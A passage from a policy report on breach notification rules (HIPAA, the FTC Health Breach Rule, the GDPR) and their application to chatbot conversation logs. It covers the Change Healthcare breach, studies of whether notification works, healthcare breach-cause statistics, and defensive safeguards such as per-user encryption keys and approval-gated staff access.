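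HHS refused to require notice after every impermissible disclosure. It gave the example of a fax sent to the wrong doctor's office, where the doctor calls to say he has destroyed it. HHS thought a letter to the patient would achieve nothing in such a case, and that requiring one would make organizations send many such letters every year.

Lawyers disagreed with HHS about how much had changed. *Summary of the New HIPAA/HITECH Omnibus Regulation*, from the law firm Wiley, predicted that the new test would give the same answer in most situations. Bloomberg Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Reshapes Landscape for Health Care Privacy, Security Compliance* noted that the factors resembled the old ones but the burden of proof had clearly changed. That burden matters most when a hospital doesn't know who received a file or what they did with it, because the old test left room to assume that harm was unlikely,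 while the new one requires a notice. When the hospital does know, both tests will usually give the same result.

Any rule for conversation logs would have to choose between these tests, and the case against a harm test is stronger for such logs than in healthcare. A bank can estimate what a thief will do with a card number, but a chatbot provider cannot estimate what happens if a manager finds out that an employee has written about his drinking. Its staff would have to read the leaked conversations to try, which would further intrude on users' privacy. Asking where the data went and who could identify the people in it requires less knowledge of users' lives, although the first of the four factors still includes how sensitive the information is.

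HHS also removed an exemption for data without direct identifiers, dates of birth or zip codes. Some commenters had warned that an organization would have to re-identify people to notify them, which would be costly and could itself expose them. Chatbot providers would have the same problem with conversations they have detached from accounts. HHS now requires organizations to assess whether the recipient could identify the people in the data, which suits free text better than a fixed list of details to remove. The rule still doesn't cover information that meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification.

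### Change Healthcare

The largest breach of US health data happened at a vendor. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims for other health care companies. TechRepublic's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Affects Over 100 Million People* reports that attackers were in its systems from February 17 to 20, 2024, and that UnitedHealth paid them $22 million in Bitcoin. HHS published a chronology of what followed:

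- On July 19, 2024, Change filed a breach report that put the number of people affected at 500.
- By October 22, it had sent about 100 million individual notices.
- By January 24, 2025, it had sent about 130 million and estimated that the breach affected 190 million people.
- On July 31, 2025, it raised the estimate to 192.7 million, equivalent to more than half the US population.

The figure of 500 was a placeholder, the smallest number that puts a breach on the public list. Change Healthcare was still counting the people affected, and HHS allows companies to correct their reports later. But that summer, the largest breach on record appeared on the list as one of the smallest.

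Change filed its report 150 days after the attackers' last known day in its systems. That gap alone does not prove that Change broke the 60-day limit, because the limit runs from the discovery of a breach, and HHS says that whether a ransomware attack is a breach depends on the facts. However, Change had a copy of the stolen records to analyze by the spring, and HHS tells vendors not to delay their first warning to clients while they collect patients' names. HHS opened investigations of Change and UnitedHealth, partly to examine whether they had complied with HIPAA.

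Paying the $22 million ransom did not remove the need to notify. HHS lets organizations consider a recipient's promise to destroy data, but warns that assurances from some outsiders may not be enough. A promise from criminals who have just extorted money is particularly weak assurance.

Much of the delay arose because hospitals and insurers had the legal duty to notify patients, but Change had the stolen data and had to work out whose patients were in it. UnitedHealth offered to send the notices for its clients, which HHS allows. This made sense because a patient with two doctors and an insurer could otherwise have received three letters about the same theft. HHS also said that a client's 60 days would not start until the client had the information it needed from Change. Without that concession, a small clinic could have broken the law by failing to send letters it could not address. The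 concession also meant that the clients' deadline put no pressure on Change.

Even after sorting the data, Change could not reach everyone. In January 2025 it knew of about 60 million more affected people than it had written to. Becker's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* reports that Change told New Hampshire's attorney general it could not find addresses for all the patients affected there. Change also said it could not specify which of each person's data was affected, so many people learned only that a company they might never have heard of had lost some of their records.

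Companies that run language models for many businesses could face the same difficulty. Only Notion could match its unlabeled transcripts to customers, and it did so within a day of receiving the final dataset. An intermediary with files from many clients, such as 302.ai, might need much longer. A contract could require the vendor to warn all its clients at once and to label each record with a client code that means nothing to outsiders.

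### Whether notification works

Supporters of breach notification expect that people who know about a leak can protect themselves, and that companies may invest more in security for fear of having to announce one. The best-known test is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). It covers general state breach laws, which typically protect details such as license and card numbers.

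States adopted these laws at different times, and 45 had one by the end of 2009. Romanosky and colleagues counted the identity theft complaints from consumers in each state to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in every half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations. They compared the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change in other states over the same period. This method controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They could not measure the laws' effect by counting breaches, because requiring companies to report breaches increases the number of known breaches.

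A 2008 draft of the study found no statistically significant effect of the laws on identity theft, as iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported at the time. In a later draft, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 5.7%, and in the published version by 6.1%. The later versions had more years of data, which makes a small effect easier to detect. But a result that appears only with more data is weaker support for a law than one that was clear from the start.

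The complaints are also limited evidence. Victims file them voluntarily, and in one survey 56% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their information. Companies were the source of between 12% and 35% of thefts in surveys and case files that identified a source. A notification law can do little about the rest, such as theft from a mailbox.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. iTnews put the chance of becoming a victim because of a breach at about 2%. If a breach affects 100,000 people and notification cuts the resulting thefts by 5.7%, it prevents

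100,000 × 0.02 × 0.057 = 114 thefts,

or one for every 877 letters. Thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim in 2005, so the benefit is about $7 per letter. That is more than the postage, but companies also pay for call centers and credit monitoring. The calculation probably flatters the letters, because some of the 5.7% may come from better security. The victims themselves lost only $422 on average, so most of the saving would go to banks and other businesses.

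An average for all states may hide large differences between laws. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects that scholars treat the laws as if they all did the same thing. Some require companies to notify a regulator as well as consumers, some let consumers sue, and the threshold for giving notice varies. To examine which features matter, Kesari uses complaint data since 2000 and synthetic control, which compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of states that have not. HIPAA's rule requires notice to a regulator and has a low threshold, but patients cannot sue under it.

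Hospital care may get worse after a data breach. In *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (2019), Choi, Johnson and Lehmann combined HHS's public breach list with Medicare quality data for 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. In the three years after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspect that new security measures, such as extra login steps, slowed staff down. The study cannot separate the effect of notification from that of the attack or the repairs, and hospitals that suffer breaches may differ from others in ways that also affect care. Still, it suggests that pressure to improve security can do harm if hospitals respond badly.

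Fear of publicity may also be a weak incentive. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study that found companies' share prices fell by 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect did not last. Another study found that breached companies' sales grew faster over the following year than those of similar companies.

Critics also worry about notice fatigue. The legal scholar Fred Cate argues that people who receive too many notices will stop paying attention, and that notices are inadequate if breaches cause real harm and a needless expense if they don't. If notices are inadequate for harmful breaches, that is a reason to do more than notify, but hardly a reason not to notify. HHS took fatigue seriously enough to reject automatic notice. More specific notices would also help, because people are more likely to act on a letter that identifies the conversation at risk than on one that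 says "some of your information" may have leaked.

Late notices are a greater problem for conversation logs than these averages suggest. In the Dragos experiment, attackers tried some of the stolen keys within hours, so a letter two months later would do little to protect a user who had pasted a password into a chat. HIPAA allows but does not require phone calls in urgent cases. The drawback of very short deadlines is that a company's first findings can be wrong, as Fireworks's were. A quick warning to change passwords, followed by a fuller notice, would deal with both problems.

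Enforcement has often been slow. HHS reached its first settlement over late notice in January 2017, more than seven years after the rule took effect. Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network, paid $475,000 after taking more than 100 days to report that operating-room schedules with the details of 836 patients were missing. Among the state laws that Romanosky and colleagues examined, those in Arizona and Arkansas capped penalties at $10,000, and those in Connecticut and Idaho at $25,000. A large company might find it cheaper to pay such a fine than to send notification letters. Florida allowed up to $500,000, and many states set no maximum.

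State attorneys general can also put pressure on companies by suing them. According to The HIPAA Journal, a court has allowed Nebraska to proceed with its lawsuit over the Change Healthcare breach, which the state's attorney general says exposed the data of nearly half its residents. Such lawsuits may deter other companies from delaying notification, but they come too late to help the patients whose notices were delayed.

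### The delayed update to the Security Rule

The HIPAA Security Rule, which covers the safeguards meant to prevent breaches, is more than 20 years old. In January 2025, HHS proposed the rule's first major update in over a decade. According to Bourque's *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (2026), the proposal responded to a large rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people.

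The proposal would end the "addressable" category and make encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. Organizations would also have to:

- use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- keep an inventory of their equipment and a map of how patient data moves through it
- scan for vulnerabilities every six months and test their defenses with simulated attacks every year
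- be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours.

Vendors would have to tell their clients within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. Change's clients would have learned quickly from such a warning that something was wrong, but not whose data the attackers had.

HHS estimated that complying with the proposal would cost $9 billion in the first year, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq, which describes the proposal as replacing flexible duties with prescriptive ones. More than 100 health care organizations asked HHS to withdraw it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) points out that the Change Healthcare attack has increased the pressure to adopt it. Small clinics have the best case for flexibility because they must meet the same requirements with far less money and staff, but the case is much weaker for a vendor that holds records on more than half the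 country.

The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records, has a narrower objection. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) says the proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source for either. The association has a point. HHS wanted the rule to stay relevant as technology changes, but its guidance on the encryption exemption has named particular NIST publications for years. The association's preferred source, a set of health care security practices that HHS develops with industry, is less convincing, because the association itself says HHS last updated the main documents in 2023.

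In mid-2026, HHS moved the planned date for its final HIPAA security update from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agencies use this category for rules on which they expect no action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers. The new date does not bind HHS, and the EHR Association wants HHS to start again with a new proposal. In November 2026, HHS finished a different HIPAA update, on patients' rights to their records and the coordination of care, which took almost six years from proposal to final rule, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). Until HHS finishes the security update, hospitals and their vendors remain under the existing rule, which lets them leave patient data unencrypted if they document a good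 enough reason.

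## What causes breaches and which safeguards address each cause

The known exposures of chatbot conversations are too few, and came to light too haphazardly, to show what usually causes a breach. US healthcare has better records because health organizations have had to report their breaches to HHS, with a cause for each, since 2009. Figures from hospitals and insurers can't be used to estimate the risks for a chatbot provider such as OpenAI, but they cover 15 years of breaches of comparably intimate information, during which the main cause changed completely.

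### From stolen laptops to hacked servers

*Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) analyzes 6,468 breaches that organizations reported between October 2009 and October 2024, each affecting at least 500 patient records. HHS classes network attacks as "hacking or IT incidents", a category that includes ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays.

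| Year reported | Breaches | Hacking, share of breaches | Hacking, share of records | Ransomware, share of breaches | Ransomware, share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 216 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 269 | 20% | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2019 | 511 | 61% | 91% | 14% | 11% |
| 2021 | 715 | 77% | 96% | 31% | 44% |
| 2024, to October | 566 | 81% | 91% | 11% | 69% |

Most large breaches in 2010 were thefts, but few were in 2024. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) used the same public list up to December 2025 and counted 135 thefts among 199 breaches in 2010 (68%) and 10 among 535 in 2024 (under 2%). Hacking grew over the same period. Thefts probably fell partly because hospitals moved records from laptops and paper to servers. The reporting exemption for encrypted data may also explain some of the fall.

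Counting breaches and counting the records involved can give very different results. In 2015, hacking caused a fifth of the breaches but accounted for 99% of the records, mainly because attackers took the records of 79 million people from Anthem, a health insurer.

The fall in ransomware's share of breaches, from 31% in 2021 to 11% in 2024, is not certain because Jiang and colleagues could have missed attacks that companies had not described publicly. They identified ransomware from descriptions of each case and relied on web searches for recent cases still under investigation. Their 2024 figures also use an early estimate of 100 million people for the Change Healthcare breach. With the later figure of 192.7 million, ransomware's share of the records breached that year rises from 69% to about 80%.

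### Counting people instead of incidents

HHS's public list leaves out breaches that affect fewer than 500 people. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives 2024 totals for both these smaller breaches and larger ones, and combining them reverses the order of the causes.

| Cause | Reports, 500 or more people | Reports, fewer than 500 people | Share of all reports | Share of all people affected |
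|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or IT incident | 534 | 885 | 2% | 99% |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 108 | 69,773 | 93% | 0.6% |
| Loss | 2 | 2,593 | 3% | under 0.01% |
| Theft | 16 | 822 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Improper disposal | 3 | 226 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

Hacking caused about one in 50 reported breaches but affected nearly everyone whose records leaked. Even without the Change Healthcare breach, which affected 192 million people, hacking would account for 97% of those affected by the large breaches.

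Most of the small breaches were mundane. Staff sent test results to the wrong patient or looked up the records of colleagues, friends and relatives. Small breaches in the "unauthorized access or disclosure" category affected fewer than three people each on average. Breach notices can also cause breaches. Solara Medical Supplies, which serves people with diabetes, had to report a second breach after it sent 1,531 letters about the first to the wrong addresses.

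Hacking has replaced theft as the leading cause of large breaches, but misdirected and improperly opened records are still by far the most common kind of incident. Counting the people affected, rather than the incidents, better shows where a company could lose everything at once, but it is a poor measure of how much each person suffers. A woman whose colleague reads about her depression treatment may be worse off than most of the people whose insurance claims criminals took from Change Healthcare. Federal enforcement follows the size of the breach. The HHS Office for Civil Rights opened investigations into all 663 large breaches from 2024 and only two of the small ones.

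Among the large breaches Ignatovski studied, the median number of people affected was 3,790, but the average was 96,461. The largest 1%, or 67 breaches, accounted for 55.5% of everyone affected, and 43 of those 67 involved a vendor. One vendor often holds records for many hospitals, so a single break-in can expose them all. Vendors' share of the largest breaches therefore doesn't show that their security is weaker.

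Vendors were involved in 22.1% of large breaches from 2009 to 2013, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019 and 36.6% from 2020 to 2025. Over the whole period, they were involved in 29.5% of breaches, which accounted for 44.8% of the people affected. The 44.8% is almost certainly too low because the dataset must be missing the Change Healthcare breach, which affected 192.7 million people. The study's standard deviation is about 1.1 million people, which would be impossible if the dataset included a breach of even 100 million. Adding Change Healthcare would raise the vendors' share of people affected to about 58%.

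In 2013, HHS made vendors directly liable under its security rules, but the rate of vendor involvement barely changed. Ignatovski suggests that liability may not be enough without specific security requirements, but acknowledges that the rate might have risen sooner without it. Hospitals were also giving vendors more data during these years, which would increase vendor breaches even if each vendor became safer.

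### Why other datasets give different answers

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in all industries from November 2024 to October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies, supplied cases. Among breaches other than staff mistakes and insider misuse, 31% began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with the abuse of a login.

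Login abuse had a 22% share a year earlier, but some of the drop comes from a change in categories. Verizon began separately counting "pretexting", in which an attacker poses as someone such as a help desk worker and talks a person into giving access. Without that change, the latest share would have been 16%. Attackers who get in another way also often use stolen logins later. Verizon reports that login abuse has a 39% share when counted at any stage of the attack. A company that looked only at the ranking of first steps would underestimate the value of protecting logins.

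Mistakes play a larger role in Australian figures. Businesses and federal agencies there must notify the national privacy regulator, the OAIC, of breaches likely to cause serious harm. Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard* attributes 193 of 532 breaches in the first half of 2025, or 36%, to human error. Over the full year, malicious or criminal activity caused 716 of the 1,205 reported breaches, or 59%, according to the OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*.

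Much of the difference from the US list comes from the reporting threshold. In the first half of 2024, 63% of reported Australian breaches affected 100 people or fewer, according to the OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024). None of those would appear on HHS's public list. The Australian figures also omit some breaches, because a company need not report a breach it judges unlikely to cause serious harm.

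A third set of figures, the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026), covers 87 breaches at public bodies in New South Wales in the second half of 2025. Human error contributed to 87% of them and malicious attacks to 24%, with some breaches having more than one cause. The sample is small, and the percentages may differ for private companies, which handle different data from government offices and universities.

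HHS allows only one cause per report, and its "hacking or IT incident" category includes phishing, malware and some cases in which patient information ended up on a public website. Yet HHS classed the accidental posting of 483,126 people's information on a vendor's website as unauthorized disclosure. An organization that left a database of conversations unsecured could therefore plausibly choose either category. Verizon would call it a misconfiguration, and would count it only if someone had confirmed that an outsider obtained the data.

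Leaving out unknown causes also biases the figures toward attacks that are easy to recognize, such as ransomware, whose operators demand money, and away from breaches such as an employee quietly copying files. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) excludes unknown causes from its breakdown, along with those classed as "other". The regulator seems to have done the same for early 2025, because the published shares of 59% for malicious attacks and 37% for human error fit a total of about 522 breaches, ten fewer than it received. Ten cases hardly affect those shares, but the problem is larger within the cyber category, where the regulator could not tell how attackers had obtained the login in 24% of incidents in early 2024.

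Verizon's sample is large but voluntary, and the company warns that it does not represent all breaches. In 2026 it included data gathered in bulk on public extortion campaigns, which could inflate ransomware's 48% share. That figure is a share of the successful breaches that somebody noticed and passed on to Verizon, not an organization's chance of a ransomware attack. Verizon also reports that outside companies were involved in 48% of breaches, but this includes flaws in purchased software. HHS's vendor category is narrower, so the two rates are not comparable.

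Judging by these figures, outside attackers are probably the main threat to a chatbot provider's largest data stores, while staff and configuration mistakes are likely to cause many smaller leaks. The provider should not use any of the percentages as its own probability of a breach.

### Matching safeguards to causes

Some safeguards reduce the chance of a breach, and others limit how much an intruder can take or understand. Encrypting stored data does little to prevent or limit a breach by someone with valid credentials, because the database decrypts conversations for any authorized account.

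| Safeguard | Main causes it addresses | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Stolen or guessed passwords | Chance | Staff can still approve an attacker's request |
| Short-lived credentials | Leaked software keys and login tokens | Chance and size | An attacker may use them before they expire |
| Prompt software updates | Known software flaws | Chance | They do not help with flaws nobody has reported |
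| Automated checks for public storage | Configuration mistakes | Chance if they run before launch; size afterward | They miss systems the company forgot to list |
| Logged and approved staff access | Snooping and stolen staff logins | Chance and size | Logs help only if someone reviews them |
| Separation of identity from content | Theft of one database | Harm per conversation | The text may identify its author |
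| Vendor limits | Vendor break-ins and excessive copying | Size, and chance if fewer vendors hold data | The provider must check that vendors comply |
| Destroyable per-user keys | Forgotten copies and backups | Size | Data remains readable while its key exists |
| Deletion on schedule | Any theft of stored data | Size | It cannot recall data already taken |

A password needs a second check, such as a code from a phone, because intruders may already have the password. In 2018 intruders tried usernames and passwords from other websites on customer accounts at the eyewear retailer Warby Parker, in a breach that affected 197,986 people. The HHS Office for Civil Rights often found that organizations introduced adequate login protection only after a breach. Adding a second check, known as multi-factor login, does not prevent every breach. Children's Hospital Colorado had one email breach because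 multi-factor login was switched off and another because staff gave unknown outsiders permission to enter their accounts.

Software cannot type in a code from a phone, so it usually presents a key, and a permanent key works for anyone who finds it. With short-lived credentials, a program proves its identity to a central service and receives a token that expires after perhaps 15 minutes, then requests another when it needs one. If Together AI's coding agent had published such a token, it would have been useless to anyone who found it the next day. The period has to be short because attackers in the Dragos experiment tried some stolen keys within hours.

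Neither measure stops an intruder who exploits a flaw in the provider's software. To prevent that, the provider has to install fixes quickly, and many organizations don't. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. When several fixes are waiting, the provider should first fix the systems that hold conversations.

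### Finding open storage and controlling staff access

An automated check for public storage goes through a provider's inventory of storage areas and databases, requests a file from each without logging in, and alerts staff or closes access if a request succeeds. Providers can run the check before every software change to help prevent exposures, and hourly afterward to limit how long any exposure lasts.

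This basic version would probably have missed the faults at Chat & Ask AI and Bondu, where outsiders could open other people's conversations after registering or logging in. A better test creates two ordinary accounts and checks whether one can read the other's files. It should also try unusual network ports, like those through which Wiz found DeepSeek's database. An incomplete inventory is still a serious problem. The HHS Office for Civil Rights found that health organizations often concentrated their risk assessments on business applications and neglected databases, backups and old systems.

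A company can limit staff access by requiring approval for each conversation an employee wants to read. The employee requests a particular conversation and gives a reason, such as a user's complaint. A second person approves the request, and the system grants access to that conversation for an hour. It records both names in a log that neither person can change. An attacker who steals the employee's password therefore cannot browse all the stored conversations, and an employee who wants to read an ex-partner's chats needs a colleague to approve the request.

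Access must also end when someone leaves. At Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants, a former contractor entered the patient record system three times, in a breach that affected about 34,310 people. The practice had no adequate procedures for ending former workers' access or for regularly reviewing activity in its systems. HHS imposed a $1.19 million penalty.

A strict approval process slows down support and abuse investigations, so staff may look for shortcuts. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the insider-misuse breaches for which Verizon knew the motive, such as when employees emailed company data to a personal account to work at home. A provider needs an approval process quick enough for staff to use.

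### Separating names from conversations

To separate identity from content, a provider keeps account details in one database and conversations in another. It labels each conversation with a random code, and a third system stores the links between codes and accounts. When a user opens their history, the chat server looks up their codes in the third system. Someone who copies only the conversation database gets no names or email addresses from the account records.

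Giving each conversation its own code protects users better than giving each person a single code. With one code per person, a chat that names its author would also identify the author of all that person's other chats. But separate codes don't hide a doctor's name in an uploaded letter, and an attacker who controls the chat server may be able to request the records linking codes to people. Keeping those records in a separate system works best when that system limits how many requests a server can make and alerts staff to a sudden increase.

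The same reasoning applies to vendors. A provider can send each vendor only the conversations it needs, without account details, require it to delete the text when the task ends, and avoid giving any one vendor the whole store. Ignatovski recommends limiting what vendors can reach because 55.6% of healthcare breaches involving vendors happened on network servers, compared with 30.8% of other breaches. Providers also need to test whether vendors follow their contracts, as Notion discovered when Fireworks kept data it had promised not to retain. A provider could plant unique web links in test prompts, as Dragos did, and watch whether anyone opens them after the vendor should have deleted the prompts. A visit would be a clear warning that the text may not have been deleted, although a lack of visits would not prove deletion.

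### Destroying the key instead of every copy

Deletion is difficult because backups and replicas may contain the same conversation in many places. Per-user encryption, sometimes called crypto-shredding when the provider uses it for deletion, makes those copies unreadable without finding each one. It works as follows:

1. The provider creates a random encryption key for each user and stores it in a separate key system.
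2. It encrypts the user's conversations before saving them, so the database and its backups contain only scrambled text.
3. When the user opens a chat, the server obtains the key, decrypts the text and then erases the key from its working memory.
4. When the user closes the account, the provider destroys every copy of the key. The scrambled conversations may remain in backups for months, but nobody can practically read them.

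A typical key is 32 bytes long, so keys for a billion users would occupy 32 gigabytes, far less than their conversations. The provider can therefore keep the keys in a few closely guarded places. It has to back them up, because losing a key by accident would destroy the user's whole history. But the backups must expire quickly, or the provider could restore a key it claims to have destroyed.

One encryption key per user works well for closing an account, but deleting a single chat requires a separate key for that chat. Destroying a key doesn't affect readable copies that the provider has put in a training set, an error log or a reviewer's queue. Encryption also doesn't stop an intruder who requests conversations through the chat server while the key still exists. A court's preservation order would have to protect the keys as well as the encrypted text, because destroying either destroys the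 evidence.

### Why deletion also needs fast detection

Deletion on schedule limits what an intruder finds on arrival, but the intruder can keep collecting. Take again the hypothetical provider with 100 million conversations a day, whose five-year (1,825-day) store is 61 times the size of its 30-day one. If an intruder copies everything and remains undetected for 90 days, the totals become

30 + 90 = 120 days of conversations, or 12 billion

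and

1,825 + 90 = 1,915 days, or 191.5 billion.

The longer retention period now exposes about 16 times as many conversations as the 30-day period, rather than 61 times as many. Shorter retention still prevents most of the loss, but three-quarters of the conversations stolen from the 30-day store arrived after the break-in. Catching the intruder on the first day would have prevented the theft of nearly all of those.

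A provider can shorten that time by learning what normal access looks like and investigating departures from it, such as a support account that opens 10,000 conversations overnight. The HHS Office for Civil Rights found that some health organizations reviewed their system records only after a breach, and others did not review them at all. Access records can reveal an intruder without containing any conversation text, so a provider can keep them longer than the chats. They still show who used the service and when, so they need protection too.

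## Which breach laws cover chatbot providers

In the European Union, one law covers almost any company that leaks personal data. In the United States, whom a provider must notify depends on what kind of company it is, which product the conversations came from, where the users live, and which details appear alongside the text. A provider can expose thousands of conversations about depression and have no clear duty under US law to tell the people who wrote them.

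### When HIPAA applies to a chatbot

HIPAA normally doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot answers a consumer's question about antidepressants, because the company is neither a covered entity nor a vendor to one. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn't have to follow the same privacy rules* say that HIPAA almost certainly doesn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Christakis, in *The health AI agent rush*, reached the same conclusion about five consumer products that connect medical records to a chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched them between January and March 2026.

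A lab result can therefore have strong legal protection at a hospital and little at a chatbot provider. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quotes Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the US privacy group, who warns that medical records lose their HIPAA protection when shared with ChatGPT. That is true of OpenAI's copy, but the hospital must still protect its own copy under HIPAA.

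If a hospital hires the provider, however, the provider becomes a business associate under HIPAA, and the two must sign a contract called a Business Associate Agreement. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI does not offer this agreement for the consumer product. OpenAI directs hospitals and doctors to separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which it says support HIPAA compliance. If an intruder stole patients' conversations from one of those products, OpenAI would have to tell the hospital, and the hospital would have to tell the patients.

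If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a personal ChatGPT account, the clinic may have to treat that disclosure as a breach, even if nobody attacks OpenAI.

Marketing language is a poor guide to whether HIPAA covers a chatbot provider, and a signed agreement is better evidence. Anthropic describes Claude for Healthcare as built on "HIPAA-ready infrastructure". Geoghegan told CyberScoop that many companies call themselves HIPAA compliant when they mean that HIPAA doesn't apply to them.

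### Whether the FTC's health rule covers ChatGPT

In 2009 Congress told the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, to write a breach rule for health records that HIPAA does not cover. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, in two cases. GoodRx, which sells prescription discounts, paid $1.5 million, and the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid $100,000. The FTC said both had passed users' health data to companies such as Google, contrary to their own privacy promises, and had not notified anyone. It did not accuse either company of letting hackers in.

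The amendments in the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) state explicitly that such unauthorized sharing is a breach. They also extend the rule to many health apps. Under the text now in force, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, a product must meet several conditions:

- It keeps an electronic record of health information that could identify someone. A health care provider must have created or received the information, but the rule counts any online service that helps people track an illness, medication, sleep or mental health as a provider.
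- It has the technical capacity to draw information from more than one source, even if only one source supplies health information.
- The record is managed, shared and controlled by the individual, or primarily for them.
- The company is a "vendor" of such records, which the FTC takes to mean that its product relates "more than tangentially" to health.

Health in ChatGPT appears to meet all four. It imports hospital records and Apple Health readings, charts them over time, and lets users update their conditions and medications and choose which accounts to connect. The rule also covers tracking, so OpenAI's statement that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment should not matter. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says only that the FTC's rule may apply.

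Ordinary ChatGPT conversations are harder to classify. The FTC gives the example of a website where users log in, enter symptoms and receive possible diagnoses. The rule does not cover the site if users are its only source of information, but does if it also collects their location through a software connection. ChatGPT can draw on connected calendars and email, so it would easily meet the multiple-source part of the test.

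The last condition is the obstacle. The FTC says that a general retailer does not become a vendor of health records just because its app lists a customer's pregnancy tests alongside unrelated products. But it might if it marketed some of the app's features as health-related. ChatGPT is a general-purpose service that has added a health feature, and the rule might cover only that feature or the whole service.

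The narrower reading, which covers Health in ChatGPT but not every conversation that mentions an illness, is more convincing. The broad reading has some support from the FTC, which says that a depression app able to sync with a sleep monitor is covered even for customers who never sync one. By that logic, a ChatGPT user who has connected nothing could still have a health record there, because the app can import one. But the depression app is entirely about health, unlike most of ChatGPT.

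OpenAI has since made the boundary less clear. In January 2026, its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a separate space whose conversations OpenAI would not use to train its foundation models. Users can now ask about connected records anywhere in ChatGPT. If they disconnect a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the imported data within 30 days, but not the parts already quoted in their conversations.

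OpenAI has also changed its promise about training. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, still excludes the imported records themselves from training, but allows OpenAI to train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. Geoghegan had warned in January that OpenAI could change its terms at any time.

Where the rule applies, the company must notify affected people without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must notify the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people, and the media if it affects 500 or more residents of one state. The amendments extended the deadline for reporting a large breach to the FTC, which had been ten business days. As under HIPAA, missing access records count against the company, because the rule presumes that someone who could open the data acquired it unless the company has reliable evidence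 otherwise.

Several business groups told the FTC that Congress meant to cover far fewer products. The FTC replied that its definitions follow the statute closely. Tatum (2026), in *Ring the Alarm*, welcomes the new definitions but criticizes the agency for applying the rule inconsistently, which may be a bigger problem than the breadth of the definitions.

### The EU's 72-hour rule

The GDPR applies to chatbot providers as well as hospitals, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It covers any breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration, or unauthorized disclosure of, or access to, personal data. The company must notify a regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, the company must also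 tell the people affected without undue delay.

The GDPR lets companies report a breach in stages, because three days is often too short to find out what an intruder took. This would have helped Fireworks, whose first findings were wrong. Companies must also document the breaches they decide not to report, so that the regulator can review those decisions later. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

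A company with its main EU office in Ireland, such as Google, deals mainly with the Irish regulator. Under guidance that EU regulators adopted in March 2023, a company with no EU office must notify the regulator in every member state where affected people live, so a small foreign app developer may have to contact more regulators than Google does.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk. They would report through a single portal that also takes reports required by other EU laws. The existing rules stay in force unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to the change.

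In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and longer deadline as a way to reduce paperwork without weakening protection for individuals. Companies would still have to notify people at high risk. But they would no longer report breaches they judged to be of moderate risk to regulators, who would have fewer chances to disagree with that judgment. As with the harm test that HHS abandoned, the judgment is particularly difficult to make for conversations.

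### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, applied the GDPR to the March 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' chats. It began investigating after reading about the problem in the press. It temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data on March 30, and lifted the ban in April, with conditions.

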